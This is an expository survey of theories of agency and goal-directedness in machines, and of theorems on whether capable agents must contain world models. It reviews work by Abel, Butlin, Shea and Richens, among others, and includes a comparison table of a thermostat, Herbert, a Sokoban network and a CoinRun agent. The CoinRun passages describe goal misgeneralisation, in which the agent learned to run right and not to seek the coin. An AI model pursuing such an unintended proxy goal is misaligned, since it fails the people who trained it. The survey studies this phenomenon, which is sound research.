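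Whether a thermostat counts as adapting can depend on how we describe its policy. Suppose an improved thermostat gives the heater a short test pulse every hour, checks which way the temperature moves, and reverses its rule if necessary. It would cope with the installer's mistake, so it seems to pass Kenton's test without help from its designers. But we could also describe the pulse, the check and the reversal as parts of one fixed rule that takes in the history of readings, in which case its policy never changes.

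Abel and colleagues make a good case that a judgment about agency is incomplete unless it specifies a frame. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a much stronger claim. A car's speed depends on the frame too. It may be 50 km/h relative to the road and zero relative to a passenger, but in either frame it is a matter of fact. A realist, who thinks goals are real features of some systems, can say the same about agency. The comparison has a weakness, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues leave even a precise definition of a frame to future work.

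Realists can also argue that some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C, and an observer could credit it with the goal of doing so. That goal predicts the device's behaviour while conditions stay the same, but it also predicts that the device will supply more heat on a colder day to keep the room at 20 °C, which a device with a stuck output won't do. Abel and colleagues also cite the well-known result that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. But such a reward favours no action over any other, so it predicts nothing and scores 0 on MacDermott's measure. A frame can therefore fit the behaviour observed so far without predicting what the system will do in new conditions. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, though they leave the question open.

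Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their technical objections, they imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does exactly as well as one that is looking for cheese. MacDermott's measure gives both mice a score of 0, which is reasonable if the score measures evidence, since a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants it. A more serious objection is that when two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes impractical.

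Their most interesting objection is about how finely to describe a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, only mozzarella, or relief from hunger? Would owning the cheese legally be enough? One can always add another detail to the description that fits the behaviour so far. Experiments can settle some of these questions, as when Langosco's team offered their agent a yellow gem and a red line to find out whether colour or shape mattered more, but no experiment can settle all of them. A realist can accept that the mouse's goal has no exact boundary, just as a person may want lunch without wanting a particular lunch. It can still be a fact that the mouse is after cheese and not the top right corner.

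Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system can reveal its goals, because different systems could pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese even if it only keeps track of something yellow. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

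This is good evidence against a universal signature of goals in raw weights, but much weaker evidence on whether one can find a goal inside a particular network. The Sokoban researchers studied the activity of one network at a time and checked their interpretation by editing that activity, which changed the player's route. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges when several agents interact in realistic simulations. They accept the existing measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them.

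### Learning, reasons and coherence

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, tests whether a system acts for a goal by looking for a particular kind of learning. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an agent must have learned to respond to something in its surroundings, as a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. This requirement excludes the thermostat, whose designers fixed its responses in advance. But it includes AlexNet, a network that learned to label pictures of things such as pandas, even though AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

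According to Butlin, the difference is that AlexNet's outputs did not affect its later inputs or which labels were correct for them. In reinforcement learning, an action affects later inputs, so a system can learn to do something unrewarding now because it leads to a reward later. Butlin therefore counts a system as a minimal agent, the most basic kind, if it chooses outputs as a result of learning that was sensitive to how they can lead to later rewards.

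The condition concerns how a system came to behave as it does, so some of its results are surprising. If engineers train one network by reinforcement learning and train another to copy its moves, the two may behave identically, but only the first is an agent, because the second just learned which output went with which input. A language model trained only to predict text isn't an agent either, though reinforcement learning could make it one. A frozen policy, which no longer learns, still counts as an agent because the right kind of learning explains its actions. Butlin disagrees here with Kenton and colleagues, who don't count a frozen policy as an agent because it would no longer adapt.

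Butlin gives history this role because it supplies a standard of success. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier hearts to survive and be passed on, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. Learning can supply standards in a similar way, and an agent's goals set standards for the behaviour of the whole system. That explains why a CoinRun agent can fail, while a glacier can't. But the learning requirement seems too strict in other cases. Programmers gave Shakey its operators, and Butlin says that planning with a model supplied by a programmer isn't enough for agency. By this standard, Shakey has a weaker claim to agency than a network that learned to run to the right, even though Shakey could go round an unexpected box to reach its goal.

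Some agents do more than the minimum. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which search ahead in a model of the environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. MuZero chose the door over the coin because its model predicted a larger reward behind the door. This resembles the standard theory, with the prediction in the role of a belief and the estimated value in the role of a desire. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further than Butlin and makes the ability to model the possible outcomes of one's actions the essential property of *all* agency, which would exclude any agent that learned good habits without a model.

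Nicholas Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that such accounts are incomplete because an agent also needs some coherence among its goals. A person at a buffet wants food but also wants their friends' respect. If they keep switching between the two goals, each time sacrificing one for the other, they may end up with neither, however clever each choice was. They need a fairly stable way of trading one goal off against the other.

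An observer who takes the intentional stance looks for one set of goals that makes sense of the behaviour as a whole, so the goals attributed to the system are coherent. A realist who identifies goals one at a time inside a system may find that they conflict. Suppose a room has two proportional controllers, each with a gain of 0.4. One heats the room when it is below 22 °C, and the other cools it when it is above 18 °C. On a 20 °C day, the heater adds 0.8 degrees per step and the cooler removes 0.8, so the room stays at 20 °C, as it would with both switched off. From outside, the pair looks like one system that keeps the room at about 20 °C, although it contains two goals that each prevent the other from being achieved.

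In a 2026 summary of the paper, Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, like the ability to plan. The need for coherence grows as systems become more sophisticated, because a system with more goals and more ways to pursue them can undermine itself in more ways. This is a useful addition to the account by Butlin, who explains how a system can have a goal but says little about what happens when it has several. But coherence can't be sufficient for agency, since a thermostat with a single setpoint has no goals that could conflict.

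### Verdicts on four machines

Kenton and colleagues discuss thermostats and frozen policies, and Butlin discusses thermostats and reinforcement learning. The other verdicts in the table come from applying each definition to what researchers have found about the machines. Nobody has calculated MEG for any of the four machines, so the MEG entries are estimates.

| Test | Thermostat | Herbert | Sokoban player | CoinRun agent |
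|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Works, but adds little | Useful until a sensor reading has an unusual cause | Very useful | Useful if the goal is going right, misleading if it is the coin |
| Adapts on its own | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Adapts together with its makers or training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MEG | High for temperature | Some for cans, reduced by failures | High for boxes on targets | About equal for coin and right in training; higher for right in the new levels |
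| Butlin's minimal agency | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Butlin's acting for reasons | No | No | Borderline | No evidence for it |
| Shea's coherence | Only one goal | Built-in priorities between behaviours | Some ways of reconciling routes | Little to reconcile |

The thermostat scores well on MEG because the measure depends only on what a system does under the conditions tested, and the thermostat does the right thing in ordinary weather. Reversing the heater takes it outside those conditions. Butlin instead rejects the thermostat because it does not learn. An adaptive thermostat with a test pulse might meet Kenton's criterion, but to meet Butlin's it would also need to have learned in the right way.

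Herbert comes closer than the thermostat to meeting Bennett's unity condition, because its behaviours have different triggers and mechanisms, and "collecting cans" describes what they have in common. But they are mostly successive stages of one route to a can, whereas an animal can find food by many routes. If the wheels stop because the robot has caught on a chair leg, the intentional stance wrongly predicts that Herbert will free itself and carry on towards the can. The design stance correctly predicts that the arm will start to search, because stopped wheels are its trigger. Herbert's designers would have chosen different triggers if stopped wheels had meant something else, so the adaptation that Kenton's test requires came from them, not from Herbert.

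The Sokoban player fails to adapt on its own, even though it often finds a new route when a wall appears. The wall is part of the picture that the network receives, and its fixed policy already covers boards with walls in different places. A harder test would change the rules, for instance by making each "left" command move the player right. A frozen network would probably keep using the old commands. It has a memory, so it could in principle have learned to notice such a change, but nothing in its training required this. An observer who treats the walls' positions as facts about what actions do, rather than as input, would conclude that the player does adapt on its own. Abel and colleagues describe this kind of dependence on a frame.

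Whether the Sokoban player acts for reasons depends on what counts as searching ahead. It drops routes that it predicts will fail, but unlike MuZero it doesn't compare the values of the routes that work. It does better on coherence than the other three machines because it must deal with several boxes at once and can often keep their routes from interfering with one another.

For the CoinRun agent, the tests' results differ more on which goal it has than on whether it has one. Suppose each level is a single choice between left and right. If the coin is always on the right, an agent that always goes right scores 1 bit for seeking the coin and 1 bit for going right. If new levels put the coin on the left half the time, the same agent scores 0 for seeking the coin and still scores 1 bit for going right. Its behaviour in the new levels therefore fits the goal of going right better.

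Judging by its training history, the agent's goal seems to be the coin. Running right survived training because it led to the coin, and reaching the right-hand side earned nothing by itself. A heart's function is likewise to pump blood, not to thump, although every heart that pumped also thumped. By that standard, an agent that runs past the coin is malfunctioning. Both answers can be correct because they answer different questions. Assuming that the agent goes right is the way to predict what it will do in a new level, but explaining what its training rewarded, and so in what sense it has gone wrong, requires mentioning the coin.

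## Whether an agent with many goals must have a model of the world

Some philosophers define agency partly by the ability to model the outcomes of one's actions. Whatever the definition, an agent might need a world model to succeed, and several mathematical results concern when it does. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that anyone designing a controller for, say, airport traffic must first model the traffic. They thought the same proof would show that a brain must learn by modelling its surroundings.

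### What the good regulator theorem proves

In the theorem, a system is in some state, a regulator responds with an action, and the two together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of these always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. If it always took the action that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would vary less, so it can't have been one of the best. If both actions lead to the same outcome, a regulator that alternates between them is more complicated than it needs to be.

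Conant and Ashby call a regulator a model if it always responds to the same state of the system with the same action. By that standard, a two-line table for a heater, with 1.5 degrees of heat to add in mild weather and 2.5 in cold weather, is a model, although nobody could use it to work out what adding 3 degrees would do. If the weather never changes, even a heater with a fixed output is a model, because its response to that one state is always the same.

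John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper perhaps the most misleading Wentworth had seen on any mathematics paper. The 1970 proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. Conant and Ashby concede that some of the best regulators aren't models, but dismiss those as unnecessarily complex.

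Wentworth describes a situation that requires a model. A regulator receives some data, has to store as little of it as possible, and only later learns which of many tasks it must perform. It must therefore keep any fact that one of those tasks might need. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest store that still allows the best possible decisions contains exactly the probability of each state of the system given the data, and these probabilities are the regulator's model.

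### Agents that adapt to changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study an agent that faces the same decision in many altered versions of its environment. The agent is told what each change is but cannot practise. If its regret (its shortfall from the best possible result) stays low across a large enough set of changes, its choices determine an approximate causal model, which specifies what affects what and how strongly. The model becomes exact as regret falls to zero.

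Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. Suppose the doctor's records show that fever and infection go together, and everyone on the new ward has taken paracetamol. If infection causes fever, a normal temperature on this ward is weak evidence against infection. If fever caused infection, the drug would have prevented some infections. The records fit both theories, but the doctor needs the right one to diagnose well on the new ward.

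Richens and Everitt extract the model by mixing different changes and finding the mixture at which the decision flips. Suppose a doctor should diagnose infection whenever it is more likely than not. A fraction *q* of the patients come from an outbreak where everyone is infected, and the rest come from a population where an unknown share *p* is infected. The overall share of infected patients is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. If a perfect doctor with no other information starts to diagnose infection at *q* = 0.375, the overall share at that point is 0.5, so *p* must be 0.2.

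The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every variable in the environment. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses, so it leaves out thermostats and robots. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove the second restriction.

### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. Their agent has a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that gives an action for each combination of history and goal. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A composite goal lets the agent choose between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine in many steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

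They measure regret as a failure rate, δ. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.5, an agent with a δ of 0.2 must achieve it with probability at least 0.4. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this bound for every goal up to some depth *n*. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, the probabilities of moving between them don't change over time, and every state is reachable from every other.

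Suppose a robot's attempts to grasp a cup succeed with probability 0.7, and a researcher wants to find this number from the robot's choices alone. The researcher gives the robot a composite goal. The robot meets this goal by switching on a green light and then succeeding in at most *k* of its next ten attempts, or by switching on a red light and then succeeding in more than *k*. Every attempt uses the same movement, so the robot can't fail on purpose.

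| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green at *k* = 7. The researcher subtracts 0.5 from *k* and divides by the number of attempts, 10, to get an estimate of 0.65. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The researcher needs only the robot's first action under each goal and never has to watch it grasp anything. By repeating this for every state, action and possible next state, the researcher recovers a complete world model.

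A less reliable robot gives a less precise answer. If δ is 0.5, the robot can choose the worse light whenever that light's chance of success is at least half the other's. This is true at *k* = 6 and *k* = 7, so the estimate could come out as 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. Richens and colleagues prove that in general

error ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where *p* is the true probability. Each attempt involves two sub-goals, reaching the cup and getting a particular result, so ten attempts and a light make a goal of depth 21. For a perfect robot, the bound is then about 0.145. At depth 201 it is 0.046. Even if the robot were only guaranteed 1% of the best possible success rate, its policy would determine the probability to within 0.05, provided the guarantee held to a depth of about 16,800.

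The bound allows for ignorance of rare events. If a grasp breaks the cup once in a thousand attempts, the bound for a perfect robot at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability of breakage. The robot could therefore treat breakage as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions.

### Why immediate goals don't require a model

An agent whose goals all concern the very next step only needs to rank its actions. If it grasps better with its right hand than its left, it should use the right, whether the success rates are 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that, even if such an agent is perfect, any transition probability could be anything from 0 to 1 as far as one can tell from its policy. The researcher couldn't use the lights to find out more, because switching on a light and then grasping takes more than one step.

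### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Increasing the depth beyond about 100 reduced the error little, presumably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned.

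The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But each agent had an explicit world model and used it to choose. The method had no access to that model, so this is a fair test of whether it can recover a model from an agent's choices. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that an agent built *without* a model would contain one.

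### Random choices, poor sensors and fewer goals

The 2025 theorem allows randomness in the environment but not in the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random. An agent that always tossed a coin to choose its light would do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires δ below 0.5 and proves that the policy then still determines the model, though less precisely.

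Cifuentes also shows that a less general agent is enough. The goal "at most seven successes in ten" covers 968 different sequences of success and failure, but Cifuentes uses choices between only two sequences, such as ten successes in a row or three failures in a row. With a success rate of 0.7, ten successes in a row (2.8%) are slightly more likely than three failures in a row (2.7%), but less likely than two failures in a row (9%). By varying the lengths, a researcher can estimate the success rate with an error that shrinks roughly as log *n* ÷ *n*.

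The extension to partly observed environments applies even to an agent whose sensors give the same reading everywhere. After choosing a light, such an agent can move at random and will eventually make all ten attempts. Only the choice of light requires information about the cup. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve a goal without any sign that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent with useless sensors could be perfect without any information about the world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

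Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, tests agents on predictions about their observations instead. A low failure rate on these predictions doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the environment's hidden workings, since different workings can produce the same observations. Nayebi proves that the agent's memory must distinguish between pasts that call for clearly different predictions. This is close to Kirsh's point about making tea for guests in another room. Nayebi's results also require good performance only on average, which is more realistic than a guarantee for every goal.

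That guarantee is very hard to meet. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent with a fixed rule and no memory will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, if an agent does one sub-task 95% as well as possible and a goal repeats it 100 times, its overall chance of success is only 0.6% of the best possible. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may need accurate information about what happens when it submits an order, but none about pages it never visits. The researchers' procedure needs the transition's true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's model but can't discover unknown facts about the world.

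### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A robot could choose its light by looking it up in a table with one entry for every goal. A researcher could calculate 0.65 from the entries, even though the robot does no calculation and doesn't store that number. For a realistic set of goals the table would be impractically large, so a more compact mechanism is likely, but the theorem doesn't rule the table out.

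Researchers can test whether an agent uses a model by changing part of what it stores and seeing which decisions change. If the robot uses a single stored estimate, changing that estimate from 0.7 to 0.3 should move the switch between lights from *k* = 7 to *k* = 3. It should also change the robot's choice between ten successes and three failures. If the robot uses a table instead, changing one entry would alter only one decision. The edits to the Sokoban player's arrows provided this kind of evidence about its plans. Richens and Everitt cite a similar experiment on a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers edited its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the new position, even for positions unlike any in its training.

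Learning can provide similar evidence. If someone greases the cup, a robot that uses one estimate can adjust its choices for many goals after a few failed grasps, much as a model-based robot can when someone moves its charger.

The reverse mistake is also possible if an agent has an accurate model but plans so badly with it that its choices reveal little about the model. Probes of the agent's internal activity could then find information that the 2025 method would miss.

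### Thermostats and robots with one goal

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks's case against internal models. But the theorem does not apply to Herbert, because the robot only collected cans and no one could give it a choice between composite goals. Herbert is therefore not a counterexample, and the theorem is not evidence that it had a hidden model. A thermostat accepts many setpoints, but they all require the same kind of correction.

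The robot in the example also has to choose a light before its first attempt, so feedback can't correct a bad choice, just as it can't undo a wrong push in Sokoban. A thermostat never has to make such a choice. The heated room's integral controller follows the same rule whether a window is open or shut, so nobody could work out the room's rate of heat loss from that rule.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can nevertheless interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. They accept that this includes a doorstop, but call its model trivial because a doorstop has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it can never change. At the other extreme, a detective updates beliefs by eliminating suspects as new evidence arrives.

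The integral controller falls in between. Once the room's temperature has settled, an observer can read the controller's running total as a belief about the conditions outside. However, a total of 50 fits both −5 °C with a window open, where the room loses heat twice as fast, and −30 °C with the window shut. The controller supplies the right heat in either case, but its owner couldn't tell from the total whether closing the window would help.
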